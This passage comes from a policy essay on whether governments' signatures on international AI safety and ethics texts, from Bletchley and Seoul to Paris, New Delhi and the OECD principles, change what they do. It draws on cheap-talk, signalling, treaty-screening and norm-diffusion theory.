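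In May 2024 the Seoul ministers had planned to "collaborate in establishing safety testing guidelines", as the text published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources has it. The first such document came out in July 2026, after another meeting in Seoul. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide to testing models by software (NAAIMES is the network's new acronym). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises its advice, which is meant mainly for independent testers:

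- Decide what the test is for, then choose benchmarks that fit.
- Keep settings and scoring consistent, so that results from different testers are comparable.
- Work at getting the model's best performance, since a careless test can make a capable model look harmless.
- Keep proper logs and look for common errors.

All of this is useful, and two years is not especially slow for ten governments writing a technical standard. But the guidance covers how to measure a model, not what a government should do if the measurements are alarming. The network next plans to work on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and are harder to test than models that only answer questions.

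Some members have also published their own advice, which bears on the weaknesses of the whole arrangement. Canada's institute wants testers to disclose as much as they can and withhold only dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons. The American centre has taken the opposite approach. France's institute suggests that testers with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision. A government's testers cannot easily answer these questions without an agreed level of danger at which it would step in.

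### Thresholds for severe risk

A risk threshold marks the point at which a model becomes too dangerous to develop or release without further safeguards. Governments might, for example, set one at the point where a model could give real help to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. A threshold is of little use without a test to show when a model has reached it and somebody with a duty to respond.

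The ministers at Seoul hoped to draw up their proposals with companies and researchers before the Paris summit in February 2025. In a UK Government press release, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said countries would work together to set the points at which risks become severe.

The ministers never published a joint proposal. The closest anyone came may have been the OECD's public consultation on thresholds in the summer of 2024. The Paris summit passed without proposals from the ministers, and no government seems to have explained what happened to the proposals.

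Several governments have set other kinds of legal thresholds. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the harm a model could do, and a small model trained on hazardous biological data could be more dangerous than a large one. At Seoul, sixteen companies separately promised to set thresholds for their own models.

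Ministers did have an excuse, since they had less than nine months until Paris and had acknowledged in Seoul that they needed more data about some of the risks. But almost two years have passed since Paris, and the institutes have tested dozens of models. In November 2026 the Commons committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The first was the absence of defined risk thresholds, which ministers had promised at the Seoul summit that Britain co-hosted.

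Thresholds are the hardest item on the list because they require governments to decide how much risk to accept, a political question that testers cannot answer for them. Setting one also creates political problems later. If a popular model from a national champion crosses the threshold, ministers must either act against the model or explain publicly why they have not.

### Britain's frontier AI bill

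British ministers once intended to write some of this into law. In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After Labour won, the new government promised to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for legislation. But it did not announce an AI bill, as The Independent noted at the time.

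Ministers originally planned a short bill that would have required companies to submit their models for testing, according to Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill*. This would have given the British institute the access it still lacks. In 2025 they postponed it in favour of a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which artists and AI companies were already fighting over. In February of that year, the Guardian had reported that ministers were holding back partly to stay aligned with the Trump administration.

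The broader bill has not appeared either. The next King's Speech came in May 2026, and *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called an AI bill "conspicuously absent" from it.

Ministers have since been careful about what they promise. In October 2026 Narayan said, "We will legislate wherever necessary," which lets the government decide what is necessary. On 30 November, after a cyber-attack, probably involving AI, on the welfare department, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four guardrails for AI: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. He also invited companies to let AISI evaluate their models but did not announce a law requiring it. A day later, Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "Principles are not laws."

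Britain is making progress on a different law, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government also announced in July 2024. The bill would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would help likely victims of AI-assisted attacks, such as hospitals and water companies, defend themselves, but it would not oblige AI developers to show anyone a new model.

### From Seoul to New Delhi

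Later summits did not hold governments to the promises they had made at earlier ones. France hosted the next, the AI Action Summit, in February 2025, with India as co-chair. President Emmanuel Macron used it to promote investment in French AI. The closing statement dealt mainly with access to AI, jobs and energy use, and contained no new duties on frontier safety. About 60 countries and organisations endorsed the statement, including China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Brazil and the EU.

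The United States and Britain refused to sign. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The Americans did not explain their refusal in such detail, but Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States had also left its AI Safety Institute's staff out of its delegation. Both governments apparently saw some disadvantage in signing.

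The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but both endorsed the one from India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. China was also among the 86 countries and two organisations that endorsed it at first, and the number of endorsers later rose to 91. Reuters found no concrete commitments in the text.

Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that international texts on AI routinely pair its opportunities with its risks. The Bletchley Declaration also did this, citing both prosperity and "catastrophic" harm. The pairing makes it easy for each new summit host to keep the familiar language while shifting the emphasis from danger to development, as France and India did.

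The table counts the specific duties in each text, meaning those that concern the safety of frontier AI and name something an outsider could look for, even if the verb is weak. Another reader might reach slightly different totals.

| Text | Endorsers | Specific duties | What they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 2 | Research network; public capacity to test models |
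| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | 7 | Tests before and after release; investment in testing; sharing results; best practices; staff exchanges; joint research; common methods |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 2 | Support for institutes; a network between them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | 4 | Threshold proposals; testing guidelines; sharing practices and test data; further scientific reports |
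| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 | 0 | None |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 91 | 0 | None |

The two largest groups of signatories agreed to the least. This may not mean that governments gave up depth to get more signatures, because the summits differed in much more than size. Britain chose its guests for a meeting about frontier risks, while France and India invited many more countries and set agendas that focused more on growth and access. The American administration also changed between Seoul and Paris, and a smaller summit in 2025 might have produced a text with just as little substance.

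Comparing texts from the same summit removes some of these differences. At Bletchley the smaller group took on more duties than the larger one, but in Seoul the larger group took on more. Who takes part may matter less than what the host asks them to agree to.

Britain will have another chance as host when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety based on the four guardrails, and has asked AISI to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Commons committee is gathering evidence on a global convention on AI safety, a more ambitious idea. China, India and the United States all belong to the G20, so a compact with specific duties would cover most of the world's frontier developers. It would also need the agreement of the governments that, in 2019, were willing only to take note of the OECD's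 recommendations to them.

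## Are the signatures cheap talk?

The AI summit texts with the most signatures, those from Paris and New Delhi, contained no specific duties on frontier safety. One explanation is that signatures are cheap talk, and that governments will sign anything that places no burden on them. That would also explain why so few of them implement AI principles.

Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) gives the example of a company that wants to hire a woman called Sally for one of two jobs. The demanding job suits an able person, who would be bored and perform badly in the other. If Sally wants the job that suits her, the company can believe what she says about her ability, because a lie would land her in the wrong job. But if the demanding job pays so well that she would want it regardless, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company will learn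 nothing from her claim.

A government has little reason to lie when it announces that it will use the OECD's definition of an AI system, because the main benefit of a common definition is having laws that match other countries'. When it announces its commitment to accountable AI, it is more like the Sally who wants the better-paid job, because it would like voters and allies to believe the announcement whether or not it is true.

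Many cases are in between, because the sender wants to exaggerate, but only a little. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such a sender can credibly communicate only in broad categories. As an invented example, suppose that governments' willingness to implement a text ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and that each government wants to seem 0.1 more willing than it is. Nobody would believe exact figures, since a government at 0.2 would claim to be at 0.3. But governments could still credibly say whether they were above or below 0.3. Listeners would then put the lower group at its average, 0.15, and the upper group at 0.65. The government at 0.2 wants to be put at 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it does best by admitting that it belongs to the lower group. If governments wanted to seem 0.25 more willing than they were, no such dividing line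 would exist and listeners would learn nothing from their statements.

Laboratory results broadly fit this theory. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as senders' and receivers' preferences diverged.

The theory suggests a fairly innocent reason for vague wording. Governments with partly conflicting interests may be unable to say anything more precise that others would believe. But even a vague message is informative only if some governments send it and others don't, so endorsing a text that every government endorses is not informative.

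Promises about future conduct can also be hard to believe, as Farrell and Rabin show with a prisoner's dilemma. Two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, each decide how hard to work on a joint project. If both work hard, each gets a payoff of 7, and if both slack, each gets 6. If only one works hard, that person gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Roberto has no reason to believe a promise from Susan to work hard, because she does better by slacking whatever he does, and she wants him to work hard whatever she plans to do.

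The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, made the same comparison at a summit on military AI in February 2026. He said governments were caught between putting responsible restrictions in place and not wanting to limit themselves relative to their adversaries (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

This may help explain why governments kept some of their promises from Bletchley and Seoul and not others. They published a shared scientific report and linked their testing institutes, and had little to gain by cheating on either promise. They never proposed the risk thresholds, which might have held back their own companies. But the report and the network were also inexpensive, which alone could explain why governments delivered them.

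### Paying now or paying later

When interests conflict, a government has to make its message costly if it wants others to believe it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to do this. They can sink costs, which means spending resources up front, for instance by mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they fail to follow through. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, because it usually comes from voters or other groups at home who are watching.

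In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. Real leaders sometimes bluff, and Fearon acknowledged that the model does not explain why.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these ideas to AI. It treats votes in multilateral bodies and public commitments to test AI models as ways of tying hands, and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs. On this view, a signature on an AI text need not be cheap talk. But a public promise ties a government's hands only if somebody will punish the government for breaking it, and there are few signs of that with AI principles. In November 2026 a British parliamentary committee complained that the risk thresholds planned at Seoul still did not exist. That complaint is about the closest thing to an audience cost so far, and it seems to have done the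 government very little harm.

Scholars disagree about whether audience costs matter much even in military crises, when the public is watching. According to the encyclopedia article *Audience cost*, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue that there is no evidence of them in any crisis since 1945, and that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about a leader's consistency. Other researchers think leaders can often justify backing down. *Autocratic Audience Costs*, however, argues that even undemocratic leaders can suffer at home for backing down, provided that domestic groups dislike it and can coordinate to punish them.

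If voters seldom punish a leader for abandoning a military threat, they are unlikely to punish one for neglecting a principle on explainable AI that few of them have heard of. Campaigners, legislators and companies follow the subject more closely, so any punishment would probably have to come from them.

Sunk costs are easier to find. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI before the Bletchley summit, which is better evidence that it took the risks seriously than its signature on the declaration. The €20,000 annual fee for joining GPAI is so small that paying it is almost no evidence of a rich country's commitment.

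### What a signature reveals

Suppose that 30 out of 100 governments intend to implement a text, but outsiders don't know which ones. If there is no penalty for signing without implementing, all 100 may sign. The chance that any given signatory is sincere is then still 30%, so outsiders learn nothing from its signature. UNESCO's recommendation comes close to this case because UNESCO's members adopted it by consensus.

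Now suppose governments expect journalists or inspectors to expose signatories that do nothing, and that this deters four in five of the insincere governments from signing. All 30 sincere governments sign, along with 14 of the other 70. The chance that a signatory is sincere is then

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.30 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 68%

The figure depends heavily on how well exposure deters insincere governments. If it deters only half of them, the figure is 46%. Exposure might also deter governments that mean well but doubt they can deliver. If it kept away a third of the sincere governments and still kept away four in five of the insincere ones, the figure would be 59%.

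A signature becomes more informative here because fewer governments sign. A summit host may therefore have to choose between a long list of signatories and a meaningful one, and most hosts want to announce a long list.

In all of these cases, the same 30 governments intend to implement the text. Exposure helps outsiders identify them but doesn't change what any government does. In reality, exposure might also push some insincere governments to implement the text, but a high rate of compliance among signatories would not prove that this had happened.

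### Screening or constraint

Political scientists have debated this problem using a treaty that requires much more of governments than the AI principles do. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports, and each member decides when to accept. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted Article VIII restricted these payments in 26% of the years recorded, compared with 76% for countries that had not.

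Governments that made the promise may differ from those that did not in other ways that affect their behavior, so comparing the two groups would not show how effective the promise was. Von Stein compares this to testing a drug by letting people choose whether to take it, since those who take it may differ from the rest in ways that affect their health.

The IMF had also encouraged countries to accept Article VIII only after removing most or all of their restrictions. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, starting about four years before they signed. Much of the improvement therefore came before they signed.

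Beth Simmons, another political scientist, had tried to account for such differences by controlling for economic conditions and other measurable factors, and found that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. When von Stein added a statistical correction for factors that researchers cannot measure directly, such as political will, the effect was 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost zero after that. She concluded that Article VIII mainly screened out governments that were unlikely to comply, because joining took enough effort to deter them.

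Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that has made the effort to join still risks its reputation if it later breaks its promise. It may also have removed its restrictions early because it was planning to sign, in which case the treaty was partly responsible for their removal.

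They also disputed von Stein's statistics. They argued that selection explained little of the difference between her estimate and Simmons's, and that most of it came from other modelling choices, especially how each study accounted for the time since a country's last restrictions.

Simmons and Hopkins then paired countries that signed with similar countries that did not, matching them on factors including past restrictions, economic conditions, democracy and openness to foreign capital. They found matches for 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories they could study. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to have restrictions. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot rule out the influence of unmeasured differences between the countries.

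Simmons and Hopkins are right that a treaty can both screen and constrain the states that sign it, but the size of the constraint remains uncertain. Lupu (2013) later argued in *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* that earlier methods had significant limitations and that researchers should account for which treaties each state prefers.

Neither side's argument is encouraging for AI principles. Simmons and Hopkins think treaties constrain governments by putting their reputations at risk, and that governments risk more with a treaty than with a general policy declaration. The AI texts are closer to declarations. In Von Stein's account, signing screened out governments that were unlikely to comply because the IMF pressed governments to reform before they signed. UNESCO did nothing similar before adopting its recommendation.

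Governments that adhere to the OECD's AI principles may have been slightly more committed to begin with, since they report more AI initiatives than other governments do, but their greater wealth could also explain the difference. At worst, signing an AI text may neither change a government's policy nor show that it was already committed.

### Texts that ask for very little

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 fits the cheap-talk explanation almost perfectly. Shortly before the summit, the secretariat of the Council of the EU sent member governments' officials a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and six times the participants only "take note of" something, such as a charter on access to AI or a playbook on training workers. The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), still refers to "voluntary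 and non-binding guidelines and principles". Dozens of governments endorsed it, but their signatures are very weak evidence of what they plan to do.

The other AI texts are more substantial, but they are also vague in important places, and none sets a penalty for governments that ignore it. Governments have also preferred funding research to giving people a way to complain, as one would expect if signing had not changed their plans.

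Vague wording and missing penalties are weaker evidence of insincerity than they look, because sincere governments might want them too. A government that intends to follow a principle may prefer vague wording because it does not yet know what following it will involve. It may also resist penalties because it worries about being punished for not doing something it cannot afford.

### Refusing to sign

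Governments bargain over wording and sometimes refuse to sign, which would be odd if signing had no consequences. The United States was the last G7 government to join GPAI. According to The Next Web's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020), White House officials feared that the group would harm American technology companies, even though its recommendations would not be legally binding. Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel* reports that the United States joined after a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. WIC News quotes Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, as saying that officials had worked hard to make clear that "it would not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

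Officials would hardly have spent a year on this if they had thought membership was meaningless. But they joined only after using that year to make sure GPAI could not constrain them. The episode suggests that governments care about what they sign, and that a finished text may require little because they have negotiated away any demanding commitments. The New Delhi draft also went through revisions, even though it was almost entirely voluntary.

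The summits on the military use of AI, a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea, are a useful comparison. Each has produced a non-binding text for governments to endorse. The table draws on RSIS, a Singaporean research institute, for the first two summits, and on Waldersee and a later list from Spain's foreign ministry for the third.

| Summit | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
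|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The A Coruña text contained 20 principles, including keeping humans responsible for AI-powered weapons and sharing information about national oversight. Fewer than half of the 85 countries attending endorsed it on the day. Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document.

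RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) treats endorsement of the text as a measure of how far governments support limits on military AI. This is plausible, but such support was not the only influence on which governments endorsed it. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Others may have needed more time, since the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) now lists ten more endorsers than it had at the summit.

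According to RSIS, even this text omitted an expert commission's recommendation for a legally binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. RSIS thought the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration just over two weeks after refusing to sign the text on military AI at A Coruña, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. Neither country had changed government in between. Unlike the A Coruña text, the New Delhi declaration required almost nothing of its signatories. The comparison isn't clean, because military AI is a more sensitive subject and the hosts were different, but it suggests that governments notice what a text would require of them.

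### Could refusing be cheap talk too?

A defender of the cheap-talk explanation could reply that refusing to sign is cheap talk too. A government can reject an international statement to impress supporters at home, and may give up no more by refusing than by signing. The American refusal in Paris in February 2025 fits this reply well. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Trump administration disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Many of the administration's supporters dislike the same things.

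Britain's refusal to sign the same statement is harder to explain as a signal to voters. Law Gazette suggests that Britain found the text too weak, which is roughly the opposite of the American complaint. A demand for "practical clarity" on global governance probably impressed few British voters. Ministers may instead have wanted to please the Trump administration, in which case the refusal would still be cheap talk, but aimed at an ally.

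This reply explains publicized refusals better than quiet ones. Dozens of the governments at A Coruña did not sign, and few seem to have tried to win credit for it at home. The reply also doesn't easily explain why American officials negotiated over GPAI for a year when they could have refused at once and told voters. And if signing and refusing both always count as cheap talk, no government's choice could be evidence against the cheap-talk explanation.

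A better objection to treating refusals as proof that signatures mean something is that a refusal may show only that a government doesn't want to endorse certain words. The Trump administration would probably have objected to the Paris statement's references to diversity whether or not it intended to carry out the rest. Signatures can reveal which governments are sincere only if signing has worse consequences for those that plan to do nothing, and refusals are weak evidence that it does.

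The explanation therefore holds only if it allows for governments sometimes refusing to sign. They bargain until a text requires little of them, refuse it if it still requires too much, and otherwise sign and carry on with the policies they already had.

### What would prove the explanation wrong

One way to refute even the careful version would be to find governments that were penalised for breaking their promises. For example, GPAI might suspend a member that had stopped meeting its conditions, or a parliament might force out a minister who had ignored a commitment. The penalty would also have to change behaviour, by leading other signatories to take their own promises more seriously.

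Another way to show that the signatures matter would be to find that signing led governments to do things they had been resisting. Researchers could test this with the A Coruña list by checking, over the next few years, whether its 45 endorsers share more information about their oversight of military AI than similar governments that attended but did not sign. If they do not, it will be hard to argue that their signatures meant much. If they do, researchers will still need to check how much both groups shared before February 2026, because the endorsers may already have been more open.

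Internal government papers could be more revealing, but they often stay secret for decades. If they showed that officials warned ministers that signing a text would oblige them to change a particular policy, and that the ministers signed and then changed it, the careful version of the cheap-talk claim would be wrong in that case.

The best evidence against the explanation so far is the AI safety institutes that Canada and South Korea launched after endorsing the Seoul Declaration, since both governments had to spend money on them. But Canada had announced the funding for its institute in April 2024, a month before the summit, so at least part of the change came before the signature, as it did with the IMF's members.

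## Do signatures change governments slowly, by spreading norms?

Canada funded its AI safety institute before it endorsed the Seoul Declaration, but after Britain and the United States had announced theirs. It may have been following their example. If so, looking for the effect of a single signature is the wrong test, because governments change gradually as they learn from one another what a responsible government does about AI.

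Political scientists call this process norm socialization. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as liberal democracies. Scholars disagree about why governments come to follow norms, and their answers lead to different predictions about AI.

### The life cycle of a norm

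In Finnemore and Sikkink's account, a norm starts with a few people who care about it, whom they call norm entrepreneurs. At first, these people have to persuade governments one by one. One such entrepreneur, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and later helped found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention, which protected wounded soldiers and the people treating them.

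Once enough governments have agreed to a norm, it reaches a tipping point and the rest adopt it quickly, in a cascade, even without much pressure at home. They want to look legitimate and belong to the group, or their leaders want others to think well of them. Eventually people stop arguing about the norm, just as hardly anyone now debates whether women should vote.

Women's suffrage is also their best example of the timing. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848, when American campaigners met at Seneca Falls, and 1930. About 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but some that acted later had faced none.

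Finnemore and Sikkink estimate that a norm tips only after at least about a third of the world's states adopt it, though they admit that nobody has a good theory of why norms tip when they do. It also matters which states adopt it. The two call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. France and Britain made land mines, for example, so their support for a ban mattered more than that of a country with no mines. Many norms never tip. The campaign against alcohol failed, even though it involved many of the same people as the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage.

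The suffrage figures count countries that changed their voting laws, so the equivalent for AI would be countries with binding AI rules. The EU's 27 members, China and South Korea make 29, or 15% of the United Nations' 193 members, while the tipping point of a third would be 64. A few other countries have passed AI laws recently, but not enough to close the gap. The count is also generous, since the 27 EU countries got their rules from one act. If signatures counted instead, AI principles would have passed the tipping point in a single day in November 2021, when UNESCO's 193 members adopted its recommendation.

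### Promises that critics can use

The life cycle leaves out what happens when a government signs without meaning it. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink dealt with that case in 1999, in what they called the spiral model, which they based on human rights in 11 countries, including Chile, Poland, Kenya and Indonesia. Risse and Ropp, in *Introduction and overview*, the opening chapter of a 2013 book that revised the model, describe five phases:

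1. **Repression.** The government abuses people, and little information gets out.
2. **Denial.** Campaigners abroad publicise the abuses, and the government rejects their right to judge it.
3. **Tactical concessions.** The government frees a few prisoners or signs a treaty to get its critics "off their backs".
4. **Prescriptive status.** It accepts the norm as valid, changes its laws and sets up institutions.
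5. **Rule-consistent behaviour.** It actually follows the norm, and keeps doing so.

The model differs from the cheap-talk explanation in its third phase. The government thinks it is giving up almost nothing by making a concession, and at the time it may be right. But the concession encourages opponents at home to organise, and they can now quote the government's own promise. An empty signature can therefore constrain the government later, though it doesn't always, because some governments respond to the new opposition with more repression.

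Risse and Ropp acknowledge serious weaknesses in the 1999 version. It treated governments that broke their promises as unwilling to keep them, when some were unable to. It also assumed that a core of democracies followed the norms and could teach them to everyone else, and did not consider that those democracies might start violating the norms.

The revised model includes conditions that make compliance more likely. One, according to Risse and Börzel (2012) in *Human Rights*, is that the people who must change their behaviour take orders from the government. A government can more readily stop an army with a clear chain of command from torturing prisoners than change what private citizens or companies do.

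This would explain some of the slow progress on the OECD's values-based principles, which mostly concern how companies behave. It does not explain why so few governments publish registers of their own algorithms, since ministers can order their ministries to do so.

### Copying without conviction

A government may also follow a norm without believing in it or fearing criticism. *How to Influence States* (Goodman and Jinks, 2004) calls this acculturation. A persuaded government has considered the reasons for a policy and found them convincing, while an acculturated one adopts the policy because governments like it have done so and standing apart would be uncomfortable. Their later book, *Socializing States*, lists mimicry among the forces involved and distinguishes acculturation from persuasion and from material rewards or penalties.

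In the sociology paper *World Society and the Nation-State*, Meyer, Boli and colleagues (1997) had already described what such copying might look like. They imagine that explorers discover an unknown society on an island, and predict that it would soon have a constitution, ministries, economic statistics and a development plan much like everyone else's, whatever its own traditions. Making these things work would be much harder. They point out that "it is easier to create a cabinet ministry" than to build schools, and that a state that cannot even produce a plan can still put the goal into a statement of its values.

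Decoupling means formally accepting a standard without changing practice. Meyer and colleagues expected the people of their hypothetical island society to become cynical about it and to respond mainly with more planning.

Decoupling and cheap talk are easy to confuse because both predict signatures without much change in practice. Under decoupling, a government copying its peers will go on to create what they have, such as a strategy, an advisory council and an AI office. Cheap talk predicts none of this, because a government that signed only because signing required nothing of it has no reason to do anything afterwards. The AI record looks more like decoupling, since most adherents to the OECD text have written a national strategy and some have since updated theirs.

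This reading has two difficulties. Meyer and colleagues expected decoupling to be worst in poorer countries, which lack the means to implement what they copy, but most of the governments in the OECD's survey are rich. A national strategy can also help attract investors, so a government might write one even if no other country had.

### The travels of a definition

The OECD's definition of an AI system is the best evidence that an AI text has spread. It appears in almost the same words in the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention. The table shows how three parts of the wording changed.

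| Text | Objectives | Outputs named | What they influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | "Human-defined" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Real or virtual environments" |
| European Commission's draft AI Act, April 2021 | "Human-defined" | The same, plus content | The environments the systems interact with |
| European Parliament's version, June 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | "Physical or virtual environments" |
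| OECD, November 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | "Physical or virtual environments" |
| Council of Europe convention, May 2024 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| EU AI Act, June 2024 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD said it added "content" in its 2023 revision to make clear that the definition covered generative AI. It also wanted to make clear that a system's objectives might be implicit, and it replaced "real" with "physical" partly to match other international texts.

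Influence ran in both directions. The Commission had "content" in its draft definition more than two years before the OECD did, and Parliament had "explicit or implicit" five months before. According to *OECD’s Revised AI Definition*, an unsigned article from the time, members of the European Parliament wanted to be consistent with international partners and tried to guess what the OECD would write. EU negotiators then put off the definition until the OECD had finished its own. The OECD adopted its new text on 8 November 2023, and *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* reported that the EU was expected to use it. The negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act a month later.

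The convention's definition of an AI system stays closest to the OECD's. In the passage quoted in the legal commentary *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the only substantive change is that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence environments. The EU made a larger change. The OECD notes only in a separate sentence that systems differ in their autonomy, while the AI Act includes some degree of autonomy in the definition, so software with none falls outside the law.

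This is real influence on binding texts, but it is doubtful evidence of a norm spreading. A norm involves a sense of what one ought to do and disapproval of those who break it, but nobody disapproves of a country for defining AI differently. A shared definition is useful because others use it too. The governments involved also overlapped heavily. Of the EU's 27 members, 22 belong to the OECD, so to some extent the same governments wrote the same definition three times.

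American states had no seat at the OECD and no commitment to it, yet Colorado's 2024 AI law and a California law from the same year use nearly the same definition of AI as the OECD. The lawmakers probably just wanted wording that companies and courts would recognise.

A definition can still have consequences. Meyer and colleagues describe how UNESCO's statisticians, who needed comparable enrolment figures in the 1950s, chose to report on six years of primary school and two three-year stages of secondary school. Over the following decades, many countries organised their schools this way, generally without checking whether it suited them. The definition of AI matters in a similar way because it determines which products a law covers, but a government can attach any rules to it, or none.

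### What the numbers can show

Most quantitative research on international AI policy compares the content of policy texts. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13 documents issued between 2018 and 2025 by the EU, the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six by hand, and software sorted sentences from all 13 by topic. The team found 157 concepts and grouped them into ten themes. Eight of the documents came from the EU or its advisers, so the themes probably lean towards European concerns. Golpayegani and colleagues also think non-binding texts have had limited practical effect, but their method could not test this because it did not cover what governments did.

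Natorski reports that Anna Jobin and colleagues found in 2019 that ethical guidelines from governments and companies converged on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed substantially over what these meant and how to apply them. This pattern is consistent with decoupling, since governments can adopt the same words more easily than the same obligations, but one would also expect it from any attempt to agree on ethics.

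Similar documents do not prove that governments copied one another, because the governments may all have been responding to the same technology. Researchers on women's suffrage dealt with this problem by studying when each country gave women the vote. A similar study of AI strategies could estimate, for each year, the chance that a country without a strategy adopts one. If governments copy their peers, that chance should rise with the share of their peers that already have a strategy.

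Suppose that 20% of countries surrounded by adopters write a strategy in a given year, compared with 10% of other countries. Some of that gap will exist because rich countries tend to have rich neighbours, so the comparison has to be between countries with similar incomes, and within the same year because the release of ChatGPT affected everyone at once. If a gap still remained, copying would be a good explanation. Nobody seems to have settled the question this way for AI principles.

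AI strategies have spread rapidly since 2017, first among richer countries and then among emerging economies, which is compatible with a norm cascade. However, foreign donors have paid for many of the assessments that encourage poorer countries to write these strategies, and a government that accepts this free help is responding to an incentive as well as to other countries' example.

### Quoting the text back

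If the spiral model applies to AI, critics should be using governments' signatures against them. There are a few cases.

In November 2019, six months after the United States endorsed the OECD principles, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, whose software assessed job applicants from video interviews, partly by analysing their faces. The group argued, among other things, that HireVue did not meet the OECD principles. The commission took no public action, but in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped analysing faces. The complaint was probably one reason, although the company had many other critics and Illinois had passed a law on AI in video interviews. The complaint was also about a company, and the group asked the government only to enforce a standard it had endorsed.

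Colombia's Constitutional Court went further in 2024. A judge had consulted ChatGPT while deciding whether an insurer had to cover an autistic child's treatment. The court let the decision stand, but it set out how judges may use AI, drawing partly on UNESCO's recommendation, and told the judiciary's governing body to issue guidance, which it did that December. This nearly fits the model, except that no campaigners had forced the issue and the judges were regulating their own profession.

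The British MPs who complained about the missing risk thresholds were also using their government's own promise against it, so far without result.

Critics have won bigger victories with binding law than with AI principles. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, because the legislation behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. That August, the English Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition had breached human rights, data protection and equality law. Both governments had endorsed the OECD principles in 2019, but campaigners who could rely on these laws had little need for principles that no court could enforce.

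### Reversals and a rival norm

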